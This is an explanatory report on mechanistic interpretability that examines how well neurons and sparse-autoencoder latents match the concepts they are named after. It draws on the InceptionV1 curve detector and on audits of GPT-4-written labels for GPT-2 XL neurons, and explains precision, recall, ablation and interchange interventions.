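# How well units in neural networks match the concepts they are named after, and what mismatches mean for claims about circuits

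## Units, labels and what it means for them to match

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that studies how a trained neural network produces its outputs by examining the numbers inside it. Training sets these numbers without anyone designing them, so researchers afterwards look for parts that seem to do something recognisable and name them after human concepts, such as a "curve detector" in an image model or a "days of the week" neuron in a language model. They then use the named parts to explain how the network performs a task, and these explanations can be no more accurate than the names.

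In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 write short descriptions of some 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-4 labelled one of these neurons "days of the week". Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) then checked a sample of the descriptions, including this one, in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. The neuron fires on "Wednesday" in a sentence about a music class every Wednesday evening, but not on "Thursday" in a sentence that begins "Thursday is usually reserved for". It also fires in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence that mentions no weekday, and it fires consistently on "Google" and "Facebook" when they come right after the word "on". Whether the name is wrong depends on what a person who uses it means to assert.

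### The parts that receive names

A network processes an input in layers, and each layer turns one list of numbers, called activations, into another. A neuron is a single entry in such a list. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A neuron takes a value at every token, so it can be active on "Wednesday" and inactive on the next word.

Early work on image models treated the neuron as the natural unit to name. But many neurons turned out to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) recount in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. A popular explanation is that a network represents more properties than a layer has neurons, so it has to spread them over shared neurons. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, treat this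 as a hypothesis, because polysemantic neurons can also arise when a layer has enough neurons for every property.

Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to get cleaner parts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It converts a layer's activations $h$ into a longer list $z$, often two to sixteen times as long, in which nearly every entry is zero on any given input, and then rebuilds the original as a weighted sum of learned directions:

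$$h \approx \sum_i z_i d_i$$

Training penalises the error in the rebuilt activations and, in the standard design, the total size of the entries in $z$. Each entry is a latent. A transcoder also has latents, but it learns to predict a network block's output from its input, whereas an SAE reproduces activations at one place. Many papers call latents "features", but it is safer to keep that word for a property or direction that the network itself represents, because whether a particular latent captures one has to be tested.

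At each token, an attention head assigns weights to tokens in the text, collects information from them in proportion to the weights, and adds the result to the running representation of the current token. That result is a list of numbers, so a head has no single activation value as a neuron does. The framework for grading labels in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) covers anything with a single number as its output, and so excludes heads. Heads usually get role labels, which describe what a part does for the rest of the network. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that heads, like neurons, are polysemantic.

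"Unit" here means any of these once somebody has measured it and given it a name. A circuit is a subset of a network's units and connections that researchers say carries out one task. The standard small example is the induction circuit, which continues a repeated sequence, so after A B C A B it predicts C. Barez and colleagues describe how it works in a two-layer model, and each step of their description relies on a label for a head's role. A "previous-token head" writes information about each token into the position that follows, so the position of C now holds a trace of B. When the model reaches the second B, an "induction head" attends to the position with that trace, which is C's, and the model predicts C.

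### The strict reading

Huang and colleagues give the plain reading of a label an exact form. Let $a(q)$ be the activation of unit $a$ on input $q$, let $S_E$ be the set of strings that label $E$ picks out, and let $Q$ be the collection of test inputs. The label is correct if, for every $q$ in $Q$,

$$a(q) > 0 \iff q \in S_E$$

A unit matches its label if it fires on everything the label covers and on nothing else. For example, a neuron labeled "days of the week" must respond to all seven days and not to unrelated inputs such as Facebook.

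A tester has to decide what $S_E$ contains before applying the formula. Huang and colleagues discuss the label "years between 2000 and 2003". Taken literally, it covers "2001", "the year before 2002" and infinitely many other expressions, so they replace the full set with a short list. They also decide that "between" includes the end points. Other labels are much vaguer. More than 30 per cent of the GPT-4 labels contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which might mean Italian food in general, the ingredients of a pizza, or both. Until a tester chooses a meaning, such a label has no definite set, so it cannot be wrong.

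### Precision, recall and F1

One exception refutes the strict reading, so researchers count exceptions instead. Huang and colleagues treat the label as a prediction of the unit: wherever an input fits the label, the unit ought to fire. Precision is then the share of inputs fitting the label on which the unit fires. Recall is the share of the unit's firings that fit the label. F1 combines the two as a harmonic mean:

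$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

In an invented example, a unit labeled "weekday" is tested on 1,000 inputs, 100 of which mention a weekday. The unit fires on 80 of those 100 and on 120 of the other 900, so it fires on 200 in all. If the label is used to predict when the unit fires, precision is 80/100, or 0.80, recall is 80/200, or 0.40, and F1 is about 0.53.

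If the unit stays the same and only the number of inputs without a weekday changes, the unit still fires on two in fifteen of those inputs.

| Inputs without a weekday | Firings on those inputs | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 12 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| 900 | 120 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| 9,000 | 1,200 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.12 |

The same unit with the same label scores very well in the top row of the table and very badly in the bottom row. Weekdays are rare in ordinary text, so a test on raw text gives results near the bottom of the table, while a test with equal numbers of inputs with and without weekdays gives results near the top. A recall figure or an F1 score therefore means little unless the mix of inputs is reported with it.

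Precision stays the same here only because the weekday inputs don't change. Huang and colleagues report that the real neuron's misses involve days without "on" in front of them, so its precision would be lower on a test set full of sentences like "Thursday is usually reserved for" and higher on one full of "on Thursday".

Detecting that a label is too narrow or too broad requires both precision and recall. Oikarinen and colleagues give the example of a unit that fires on pets and is shown six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The label "dog" is too narrow, but its precision is 1 because the unit fires on every dog; its recall is 0.67. "Animal" is too broad, with a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5. Only "pet" scores 1 on both. People very often check a label by looking at the inputs that excite a unit most and judging whether the label fits them. Oikarinen and colleagues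 point out that this check measures only recall, so "animal" would pass it.

Precision and recall have swapped meanings in some papers. Some researchers treat the unit as the detector and the concept as the truth it should detect, which is how one would grade a spam filter. Precision is then the share of the unit's firings that fit the concept, and recall is the share of the concept's instances on which the unit fires. Under this convention, the invented weekday unit has a precision of 0.40 and a recall of 0.80. The choice of convention doesn't change F1. Oikarinen and colleagues call it arbitrary and note that the literature contains both.

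### Four departures from the ideal

A miss is an input that fits the concept but doesn't activate the unit, such as "Thursday" above. A false alarm is an input outside the concept that activates the unit, such as "Philadelphia is where the Declaration of Independence". If we use the label to predict when the unit fires, misses lower precision and false alarms lower recall.

Activations are graded, so deciding whether a unit "fires" requires a threshold. Huang and colleagues set it at zero. Oikarinen and colleagues describe the other usual method, which counts only a top fraction of activations, such as the highest 5 per cent. The threshold can change how well the label matches. Suppose the 50 strongest firings of the invented unit all fall on weekdays. With a threshold just below them, recall rises from 0.40 to 1, and precision drops from 0.80 to 0.50. Anyone who calls the unit a weekday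 detector because of its top firings is describing a different set of events from someone who counts every value above zero.

The last departure is a second function, where the unit also fires on inputs outside its label that have a pattern of their own. Huang and colleagues found that in most of the false alarms they examined, the inputs were unrelated to the label but formed a coherent concept. Barez and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic only if changing its activation also affects the network's behaviour with respect to both concepts.

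Telling a false alarm from a second function takes judgement. The firings on "Google" and "Facebook" could be a second function of the weekday neuron. They could also mean that the neuron has a single function, something like "noun after the word *on*", and that GPT-4 picked out only the weekdays among its examples. But that label fails too, because the neuron also fires on "every Wednesday evening", assuming that the examples all come from one neuron, as they seem to. Precision and recall measure how common the exceptions are, but they don't show which explanation is right.

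A researcher may know all this and still keep the name. A physicist who treats a plane as frictionless knows that real planes have friction, but leaves it out to show more clearly what gravity does. This kind of description is an idealisation. An approximation is a description whose error is small and can be stated, as when the physicist measures the friction to within one per cent. With a recall of 0.40, "days of the week" is a poor approximation of when the invented unit fires. It might still serve as an idealisation if the other 120 firings make no difference to what the researcher wants to explain, which depends on how much the researcher is claiming.

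### Responding, being used, computing

The weakest claim is that the unit responds to the concept. Everything so far is relevant to this claim. Researchers can test it by observation alone, by running the network, recording the unit's activity and comparing it with the label.

A stronger claim is that the network uses the unit for the concept. Observation cannot establish this, however high the scores. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, construct a small network in which a probe (a simple classifier trained on internal activations) finds information that the network does not use to produce its output.

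The usual way to test whether a network uses a unit is ablation. The experimenter replaces the unit's activation with zero, its average, or its value from another input, then runs the rest of the computation. They compare performance before and after, measured for example by the model's preference for the right answer. Replacing the activation with zero removes the unit's whole contribution, while replacing it with the average removes only the part that varies from input to input.

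Ablation results are easy to misread whether or not performance falls. If performance holds up without the unit, the network may still have been using it, because networks often have redundant pathways that can produce the same behaviour. If performance falls, the network depended on something the unit carried, but not necessarily on what the label names. For example, if ablating the weekday neuron makes the model's answers about dates worse, the neuron might have signalled that a weekday was present, or only that a noun had followed "on".

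The strongest claim is that a circuit computes with the unit, meaning that the unit's value represents a particular quantity and later parts of the circuit use it as that quantity. The test for this claim is the interchange intervention, which replaces a unit's value on one input with its value on another and checks whether the output changes as the description predicts. Geiger and colleagues explain it with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that some location inside the network holds the sum of the first two, and that later layers add the third. The test first runs the network on (4, 5, 6) and records the value at that location, which should represent 9. It then runs the network on (1, 2, 3), but replaces the value at that location with the recorded one. If the hypothesis is right, the output is 9 + 3 = 12 instead of 6. If the location held only the first number, the output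 would be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, and if it played no part, the output would still be 6. Ablation could show that the location matters, but it would not distinguish "first number" from "sum of the first two" as clearly.

The hypothesis is fully correct if the prediction holds for every pair of inputs. Otherwise, researchers report the share of pairs for which it holds, called the interchange intervention accuracy. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which presents a general theory of the method, uses this share to express how closely a simplified description approximates the network.

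Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw a similar ladder from the theory of causality, with rungs for association, intervention and counterfactuals (what would have happened on the same input if something inside the network had been different). They complain that researchers gather evidence on one rung and state conclusions that belong on a higher one. They place automatically written labels on the lowest rung, because the evidence for such a label is that it predicts when a unit activates on new text. Ablating a circuit provides evidence on the middle rung. It shows that this ablation changes behaviour on the tested prompts, but not that the behaviour could be located only in that circuit. The rungs do not exactly match the three claims here, because an interchange intervention is also an intervention, but with a more specific prediction.

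A short label is often not enough to derive that specific prediction. Huang and colleagues use the prompt "The year after Y is". If a neuron encodes the year, then giving it the value it has for 2000 while the model processes 2023 should make the model answer 2001. The analogous prompt for weekdays gives yesterday's day, and the model has to supply today's. But a unit that signals only that some weekday is present would have the same value after Monday as after Wednesday, so swapping the two values should change nothing, even if the label is perfect under the strict reading. Predicting a changed answer requires a longer label, for example that the unit's level marks which day it is. A failed interchange test may therefore be evidence against a role that the label did not include.

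## The curve detector: one unit studied in detail

InceptionV1 is a neural network that sorts photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. Nobody trained it to find curves, yet ten neurons in mixed3b, one of its early layers, seem to respond to curved lines, each at a different angle. In 2020, Nick Cammarata and five other researchers at OpenAI published a study of these neurons that had taken months. Much of it concerns a single neuron, 3b:379, which has probably been compared with its name more thoroughly than any other unit.

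Curves suit such a comparison because a program can draw them at any angle and radius, and because mixed3b is close enough to the pixels for a person to trace the connections back to them. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an overview by the same six people, adds that curves lie between features that most researchers accept, such as edges, and those that many doubt, such as ears and cars.

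InceptionV1 computes each neuron at every position on a grid laid over the image, using the same weights each time. So 3b:379 has many values for one photograph, and each depends on a different patch. The layer then replaces negative values with zero, so the neuron fires wherever its original value was positive.

### Four claims in one name

The team split "this neuron detects curves" into four claims:

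- **Causality:** the neuron responds to the curve itself, and not to something that tends to accompany curves.
- **Generality:** it responds to a wide variety of curves, whatever their colour, brightness or texture, and over a wide range of radii.
- **Purity:** it has no meaningful second function.
- **Family:** the curve neurons together cover all orientations.

Purity is a weaker claim than it sounds. The team knew that edges and angles excite the neuron weakly, and regarded this as a natural result of how the network detects curves. On the strict reading of a label, the name would be wrong. The team was defending a looser claim, that the neuron fires more strongly the more a patch resembles a curve at the right angle.

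### From optimised images to drawn angles

The first test was feature visualisation, in which a program changes the pixels of an image step by step to make the neuron fire as strongly as possible. Every run produced curves, even when the team rewarded the program for producing different kinds of image. Olah and colleagues regard this as causal evidence, because everything in the finished image is there to raise the activation. The images also contain short lines perpendicular to the curve, and bright, opposite colours on its two sides. The team considered several explanations for these lines, including the spokes of wheels and a side effect of how the network builds the detector, but did not favour any of them.

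Feature visualisation shows only what activates a neuron most strongly, and a neuron could respond to curves at its maximum but to something else at lower strengths. To check for this, Cammarata sampled a fixed number of images at random from each band of activation, then sorted the more than 800 images by hand without seeing their activations. He called an image a "curve" if the arc had roughly the right orientation and crossed most of the image, and an "imperfect curve" if it had a significant defect, such as being too flat. "Opposing curves" were more than 45 degrees from the right orientation, and "unrelated" images had no curve.

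Nearly all of the unit's strongest activations came from curves, while most of its weak ones did not. Some of its most negative activations came from curves at the wrong orientation.

Many of the images that activate 3b:379 most strongly show clocks, so the neuron might be a clock detector. The team could check this because the neuron's value, before the cut-off at zero, is a weighted sum of activations in the previous layer. Multiplying each earlier activation by its weight shows which parts of the image contributed, and those parts were the curves. The same method revealed faint curves in many images that Cammarata had not counted as curves. He had found such curves hard to judge because looking at hundreds of arcs had given him afterimages.

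The team suggested that the neuron is a "superhuman curve detector" in these cases. That may be right, but the team relied on the network's own weights to correct the labels used to judge the network. One team member did all of the hand-labelling, and a second person labelling the same patches would have been a more independent check.

To test whether the curve neurons form a family, the team rotated photographs that excite them. Each neuron's response peaks at one angle and falls off on either side in a bell shape. As it falls, the neuron for the next angle begins to fire. This is good evidence that the neurons detect rotated versions of the same thing.

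Photographs allow only a few controlled changes, so the team then drew its own curves, varying angle and curvature. Some of these drawings raised the activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. The team found that the neuron's firings follow an exponential distribution, which has a much longer tail than a bell curve, under which such a value would be essentially impossible. If the distribution keeps that shape at such high activations, and every case without a firing counts as zero, about two cases in a million would reach this level. The drawings are therefore extreme inputs, though a large set of photographs might include some that activate the neuron as strongly.

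Tests with drawn curves also confirmed that colour and filling have little effect on the response. But a barely visible change in angle or curvature can shift it by several standard deviations. The team called the curve neurons "fragile and non-robust" and expected that changes to individual pixels could have an even larger effect. So the generality claim holds across large differences in colour or radius, but not across some tiny differences in shape.

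*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) later used the same kind of drawing on curve detectors in vision transformers, plotting the strongest response at each angle across all patches and curvatures. This shows which angles can excite a unit, but it would not show the fragility seen in the full map of 3b:379, because taking the maximum discards the nearby drawings on which the response collapses.

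The last drawings were angles, pairs of straight lines that meet. They excite 3b:379 when one line matches a tangent of its usual curve, and most strongly when the whole angle best approximates that curve. Rounding off the corner raises the response further. A straight edge at the right orientation also partly excites the neuron, which makes some sense if an edge is a curve of infinite radius. These results support the looser reading of the name. They also mean that the neuron's response has no sharp boundary between curves and other shapes, so any count of its errors depends on where a person draws one.

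### Why there is no precision-recall curve

On photographs, 3b:379 fires in about 11 per cent of cases, nearly always weakly. Strong firings are too rare to show up on an ordinary histogram of its activations. Most weak firings are not on clear curves, so most firings of the best-studied curve detector don't fit its name.

In the plot, the neuron also seemed to fire weakly or not at all on most of the images labelled as curves. The team attributed this at least partly to labelling errors, and gave it as the reason for not publishing a precision-recall curve. They used "recall" to mean the share of curves on which the neuron fires, which Huang and colleagues would call precision.

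Labelling errors can make a neuron seem to miss most curves when it has missed none. Suppose that 10,000 patches include 50 real curves, and that the neuron fires on all 50 but not on 8,900 of the other patches. If the labeller wrongly marks 2 per cent of those 8,900 as curves, there are 178 apparent misses, and the neuron seems to detect only 50 of 228 curves, or 22 per cent.

The team was right that such a number would be misleading, but without it nobody knows what share of the curves in ordinary photographs 3b:379 misses. The drawings can be used to estimate this only for clean, isolated curves.

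For the firings themselves, the team replaced counting with weighting. Each firing contributes its strength, so the quantity of interest is the share of the neuron's total activation that comes from curves:

$$\text{curve share} = \frac{\sum_{x \in C} a(x)}{\sum_x a(x)}$$

Here $a(x)$ is the activation on patch $x$, with negative values set to zero, and $C$ is the set of patches that contain a curve. This is equivalent to measuring how much curves contribute to the neuron's expected activation.

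Suppose a unit fires 100 times, 90 times at strength 1 on unrelated things and 10 times at strength 20 on curves. Curves account for 10 per cent of the firings but 69 per cent of the total activation (200 of 290). If the unit fired on curves at strength 5 instead, their share of the activation would be 36 per cent, and their share of the firings would still be 10 per cent.

For 3b:379, curves and imperfect curves make up 55 per cent of the expected activation. The other 45 per cent comes from images that Cammarata put in the other two groups. The team suspected that he had mislabelled these images or that noise in them had made the neuron misfire, and the faint curves they found make mislabelling plausible for some of them. Because they did not report a corrected percentage, this report uses 55 per cent, which is modest for the strongest example in the field.

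### Do strong firings matter more?

Weighting by strength is reasonable only if strong firings have more effect on the rest of the network. They should, because neurons in the next layer multiply their inputs by weights and add them up, so a firing of strength 20 shifts the sum twenty times as far as a firing of strength 1. At some points the network also keeps only the largest value in a neighbourhood, a step called max pooling. A weak firing beside a strong one then has no effect, so even weighting by strength overcounts it.

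But the next layer also sets negative sums to zero, so the effect of a firing need not be proportional to its strength. A weak firing can determine whether the next neuron fires when the sum is close to zero, while even a strong firing changes nothing when the sum is far below zero.

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, provide some evidence from ResNet-50, another image classifier. They set each of its channels, the equivalent of neurons like 3b:379, to zero in turn and measured how much this changed the network's accuracy and loss (a measure of prediction error) on each test image. They then ranked the images by the channel's average activation and calculated how much of the total effect, counting increases and decreases alike, came from the top-ranked images.

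| Images with the highest activation | Share of effect, three earliest groups of layers | Share of effect, last group | Share of effect, all channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.2% | 0.3–0.6% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Top 10% | 12–17% | 39% | 31% |
| Top 50% | 55–62% | 85% | 77% |

If every image mattered equally, the top 10 per cent would account for 10 per cent of the effect. In the early layers, their share is not much higher. Mixed3b is also an early layer, though in a different network, so this is a reason not to judge a curve detector by its strongest activations alone.

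Oikarinen and Weng's results don't settle whether it is wrong to weight firings by strength, because weighting still counts the weaker ones. Testing that would require comparing each image's share of the effect with its share of the activation, and they report only the share of the effect. They also average each channel over the whole image, so a photograph with one sharp curve on a blank wall would rank low even though the channel fires strongly at one position. A more direct test would be to set only the weak firings of 3b:379 to zero and check whether InceptionV1's classifications change.

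Weighting responses by strength is harder to defend as evidence that a unit has only one function. One late neuron in ResNet-50 fires strongly on snow and skiing and more weakly on dog-like animals. Weighting would make the response to these animals look minor, but it would still be a second function. Cammarata's sample included weak activations of 3b:379, so a common second function should have been visible. Olah and colleagues concede that a rare one remains possible.

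### A hand-written copy

Olah and colleagues also studied how the network builds its curve neurons. Those in mixed3b receive input from simpler curve detectors in the previous layer, through grids of weights that a person can inspect. When an early detector and a later one have the same orientation, the weights between them are large and positive along the shape of the curve. The later neuron therefore adds up evidence for small tangent curves at each point along the arc. Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same arc, so they lower its response. This explains why a nearly correct angle produces a partial response and an opposing curve produces a strongly negative one. The researchers did not understand the role of many smaller weights.

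If this account is right, it should be possible to build a curve detector from it. Olah, in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, describes how the team did this to check that they weren't fooling themselves. A small Python program set the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers, with no training. It follows the design the team had inferred from InceptionV1, in which edge filters feed simple line detectors, these feed better line detectors and early curve detectors, and those feed the final curve neurons. The copy has around 50,000 parameters but can be described much more briefly, because each family of neurons repeats one pattern at different angles.

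*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compares the artificial neurons with the originals they copy, using drawn curves. It reports that the artificial neurons "approximate the natural ones" across a range of radii and orientations.

The working imitation is strong evidence that the described algorithm is sufficient to detect curves. A vague or mistaken account would probably not have produced a working detector, since there was no training to correct the errors. Combined with the study of the original weights, the imitation is also better evidence of how the original detector works than it would be alone, because two networks can give similar outputs by different methods.

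The copy gives much less evidence about what else the original does. The comparison uses drawn curves, the inputs that best fit the name "curve detector", and the copy lacks the original's robustness to colour and texture. If 3b:379 has a rare second function in InceptionV1, that function could easily depend on the small weights that nobody understood. The copy would not reproduce it, and the comparison on drawn curves would not reveal the difference. A harder test would replace the original neurons in InceptionV1 with the hand-written ones and measure how well the network still classifies photographs.

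There is also some evidence about how the network uses the curve neurons. Olah and colleagues traced the neurons' outputs to later detectors for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature, which is where one would expect them to go. But this evidence comes from reading the weights, and a plausible connection is weaker evidence than a change in behaviour after an intervention.

### The missing curve detectors

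The family claim was the least secure of the four. When the team plotted the responses of all the curve neurons in mixed3b around a circle, there were two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. The team partly attributed the gaps to "double curve" neurons, which respond to curves at two very different orientations. But such neurons are hard to fit into a family of pure curve detectors.

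Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied a sparse autoencoder to the same layer. Some of the autoencoder's latents closely match the known curve neurons. Others fill several of the gaps by responding to curves at orientations where no neuron does. So the layer did contain information about these curves, but it was spread over combinations of neurons, and a study of one neuron at a time could not find it.

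The autoencoder also splits one of the double curve neurons, mainly into three latents, one for each of the two curves and one that still detects double curves. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the method and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on activity. As the penalty rose, the peak activation of the double curve latent fell and the peak activations of the two single curve latents increased. This fits the suspicion, but it also shows that the number and strength of the "real" detectors depend on a setting the researcher chooses.

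Gorton calls the work a very early report and presents examples without a systematic count. Mixed3b has parallel branches with filters of different sizes, and the first autoencoder was trained only on the branch that contains most of the known curve neurons. When Gorton later trained on the whole layer, even the latent most concentrated in that branch had only about 80 per cent of its positive weight there. Curve latents were among the most concentrated, so the original finding holds, but the latents from one branch may be partial versions of features that span several branches.

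Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, argue in their re-examination, *Structuring Sparsity*, that looking for one detector per angle was a mistake. Orientation varies continuously and returns to its starting point after a full turn. A standard sparse autoencoder has to describe it with separate directions and is penalized for every direction it uses at once, so the solution with the lowest penalty is to cover the circle with many narrow latents. On this account, the number of curve latents comes from the method, not the network.

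Fel and colleagues instead group directions into blocks that switch on together. In InceptionV1, one block of 16 directions stays active for curves at every orientation, and the position within the block encodes the curve's orientation. As a drawn curve turns through 360 degrees, the block's output traces a closed loop. They split this movement into components that repeat once, twice or three times per turn, which account for 59, 18 and 12 per cent of the variance respectively.

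The component that repeats twice per turn has the same value for a curve and for that curve rotated by 180 degrees. This could explain why, in the 2020 study, curve neurons in earlier layers also responded weakly to curves facing the opposite way. To check that the extra components were real, Fel and colleagues fed the block an artificial signal that repeats only once per turn, with added noise. The second and third components of the result each accounted for about 0.04 per cent of the variance, so the original ones are very unlikely to be an artefact of the block or the noise.

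That test shows that the structure comes from InceptionV1, but not that later layers use the whole loop as a single variable. In the trained network, those layers receive the outputs of individual neurons, including 3b:379, after the cut-off at zero, and the hand-written copy also works with individual neurons. But the loop does change how to read the error counts. Cammarata's 45-degree limit for an "opposing curve" was a practical choice, and if the network also represents orientation continuously, a weak response to a curve slightly off the expected angle is hard to call a mistake.

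## How well labels predict activations across many units

A team spent months comparing one neuron with its name. GPT-2 XL has about 300,000 neurons, and a single sparse autoencoder can have tens of thousands of latents, so nobody can study them all this closely. Researchers who want labels for whole networks automate both writing the labels and grading them, and the grading has turned out to be at least as hard as the writing.

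### Overlap with labelled pixels

In image models, Bau and colleagues made an early attempt in *Network Dissection* (2017). They collected a dataset of images with concept labels attached to individual pixels, so a program could compare any unit with any labelled concept. Oikarinen and colleagues set out the calculation. The program first picks a threshold and keeps only the unit's highest activations, which gives a set $A$ of active pixels. It then takes the set $C$ of pixels that carry the concept's label and divides the overlap of the two sets by their union:

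$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|A \cup C|}$$

The result, called intersection over union (IoU), is 1 if the two regions coincide and 0 if they don't touch. Suppose that a unit is active on 400 pixels, that 1,000 pixels show a dog, and that 200 pixels are in both sets. The union has 1,200 pixels, so the IoU is 0.17. If the label "dog" is used to predict the unit, precision is 0.20 and recall is 0.50. The three numbers are always related in the same way:

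$$\frac{1}{\text{IoU}} = \frac{1}{\text{precision}} + \frac{1}{\text{recall}} - 1$$

IoU can never be higher than either precision or recall. If precision and recall are both 0.5, IoU is a third. If both are 0.1, IoU is about 0.05, so a researcher who calls every unit with an IoU above 0.05 a "detector" can include units with nine in ten of their active pixels outside the concept.

A unit can also have an IoU of 0.05 when it is active only where its label applies. For example, a unit for dogs' noses might be active only on dogs and cover a twentieth of each one. With the label "dog", its precision would be 1, but its recall and IoU would both be 0.05. Measuring precision and recall separately distinguishes this unit from one that is often active outside its labeled concept.

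A larger limitation is that the program can only find concepts that somebody has already put in the dataset. Feldhus and Kopf (2025) point out in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* that methods with a fixed list of concepts can miss anything a model has learned that is not on the list. This matters more for text, where a unit might respond to a grammatical pattern that nobody would think to label in advance.

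### Labels written and graded by GPT-4

In 2023, Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to label the neurons in GPT-2 XL without restricting it to a fixed list. For each neuron, they gave GPT-4 pieces of text that activated the neuron strongly, and GPT-4 wrote a short label for what the texts had in common.

To grade the label, they used GPT-4 again, this time as a "simulator". It received the label and a piece of text, but not the neuron's real activations, and predicted how active the neuron would be at each token on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. A score of 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means the label did not help predict the neuron's activations.

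Most labels predicted activations poorly. A score of at least 0.8 means that, according to GPT-4, the label accounts for most of the neuron's strongest behaviour. Feldhus and Kopf report that about 1,000 of 307,200 neurons reached this score, while Huang and colleagues report about 1,700. Both counts are less than 1% of the total.

Huang and colleagues tested whether it was safe to rely on the few labels that did well and ignore the other 99 per cent, as a reader might reasonably do.

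### An audit of the best labels

The researchers drew 300 neurons at random from the group with scores of at least 0.8 and built two sets of examples for each. For the first set, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the label and wrote a sentence around each. If the label is right, the neuron fires on all 20. For the second set, the researchers searched a large collection of text for strings that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each string fit the label.

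Because GPT-3.5 could make mistakes, the researchers checked the sentences by hand. They found more than 95 per cent of them valid and removed the faulty and ambiguous ones. Most of the mistakes concerned labels about spelling, because GPT-3.5 has no direct access to the letters inside a token. The researchers used a program to check the sentences for those labels.

The labels had an average precision of 0.64 and an average recall of 0.50, with an F1 of 0.56. The neurons did not activate on about a third of the sentences written to fit their labels, and about half of their activations in the test were on text that didn't fit the labels. Pairing neurons with labels at random gave an F1 of 0.00. The labels clearly carry information, but they are far from correct on the strict reading.

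The threshold may explain some of this gap, because Huang and colleagues count any activation above zero, whereas GPT-4 wrote the labels from strong activations. Recall also depends on the mix of sentences in the test, and precision depends on which examples GPT-3.5 generated.

Labels about the form of words, such as their spelling, had a precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for other labels. This makes sense, since "words beginning with *an*" is a more clearly defined category than "words expressing appreciation".

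Across the 300 neurons, the correlation between simulation score and F1 was about −0.1, so within this group a higher score was no sign of a better label. Someone looking for a reliable "weekday neuron" therefore can't use the score to pick the most trustworthy labels from the top group. The scores in this group only ranged from 0.8 to 1, and a narrow range tends to weaken any correlation, so a label that scores 0.9 may still be better than one that scores 0.2.

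Huang and colleagues also tested whether several neurons with similar labels do better together than one does alone. They trained a probe, here a weighted sum of activations with a cut-off, to predict whether a string fits the label.

| Neurons in the probe | F1, neurons with matching labels | F1, random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

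With one neuron, the label is a real help in choosing which neuron to read. With 16, neurons chosen for their labels are barely better than 16 chosen blindly from the same layer. Information about the concept seems to be spread widely enough that a trained probe can recover much of it from almost any handful of neurons. Naming one of them after the concept then suggests a division of labour that the layer may not have. (Huang and colleagues separately tested whether changing the neurons changes the model's answers.)

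### Why a wrong label can get a perfect score

The simulation score and F1 differ because of how the test texts for the simulation score are chosen. According to Huang and colleagues, each simulation score is calculated from ten texts, five with the neuron's top activations and five picked at random from the training data.

Their example is a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". Half of what the label predicts is false, so its precision is 0.50. The five top texts all contain "2000", and the simulator gets them right. The error can only show up if one of the five random texts contains "2001". If a share $p$ of all texts contain it, the chance of that is

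$$1 - (1-p)^5 \approx 5p$$

If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance is about 0.5 per cent. In the other 99.5 per cent of cases, the label gets a perfect score if the simulator applies it correctly. In the audit, half of the sentences written for this label would contain "2001", so the error would be obvious.

The approximation holds only for small $p$. If the false part of the label covered something found in a tenth of all texts, at least one of five random texts would contain it 41 per cent of the time. But most labels describe much rarer things, so the random half of the test consists almost entirely of texts on which the simulator correctly predicts no activation.

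The same sampling can miss a second function. Suppose a neuron fires strongly on years and weakly on prices. The top five texts will all contain years, and prices will count against the label only if they appear in the random five. Cammarata avoided this problem when studying the curve detector by sampling from every range of activation.

### Which scores notice a bad label

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this kind of argument into two tests that work for any score. Both start with a unit, a concept that fits it, and a list marking which inputs contain that concept. In the missing-labels test, they erase half of the marks at random, which imitates a label that is too narrow. In the extra-labels test, they mark more inputs at random until the number of marks has doubled, which imitates a label that is too broad. A useful score should fall in both tests.

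They rescaled every score to run from 0 to 1 and counted any fall of more than 0.001 as a drop. A score passes if it drops on more than 90 per cent of units in every version of the test. They applied the checks to 18 scores, using real units from image and language models and simulated units that match a concept perfectly. The table shows some of the results for real units.

| Score | Units where it noticed missing labels | Units where it noticed extra labels | Passes |
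|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | no |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | no |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | no |
| Correlation, top and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% | no |
| Correlation, all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% | yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | yes |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 95.6% | 99.5% | yes |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | yes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | yes |

The problem is the sampling rather than correlation itself, which passes when the test inputs are a representative sample but fails when half of them come from the unit's highest activations. Oversampling high activations makes the score behave more like recall, which can't distinguish "pet" from "animal".

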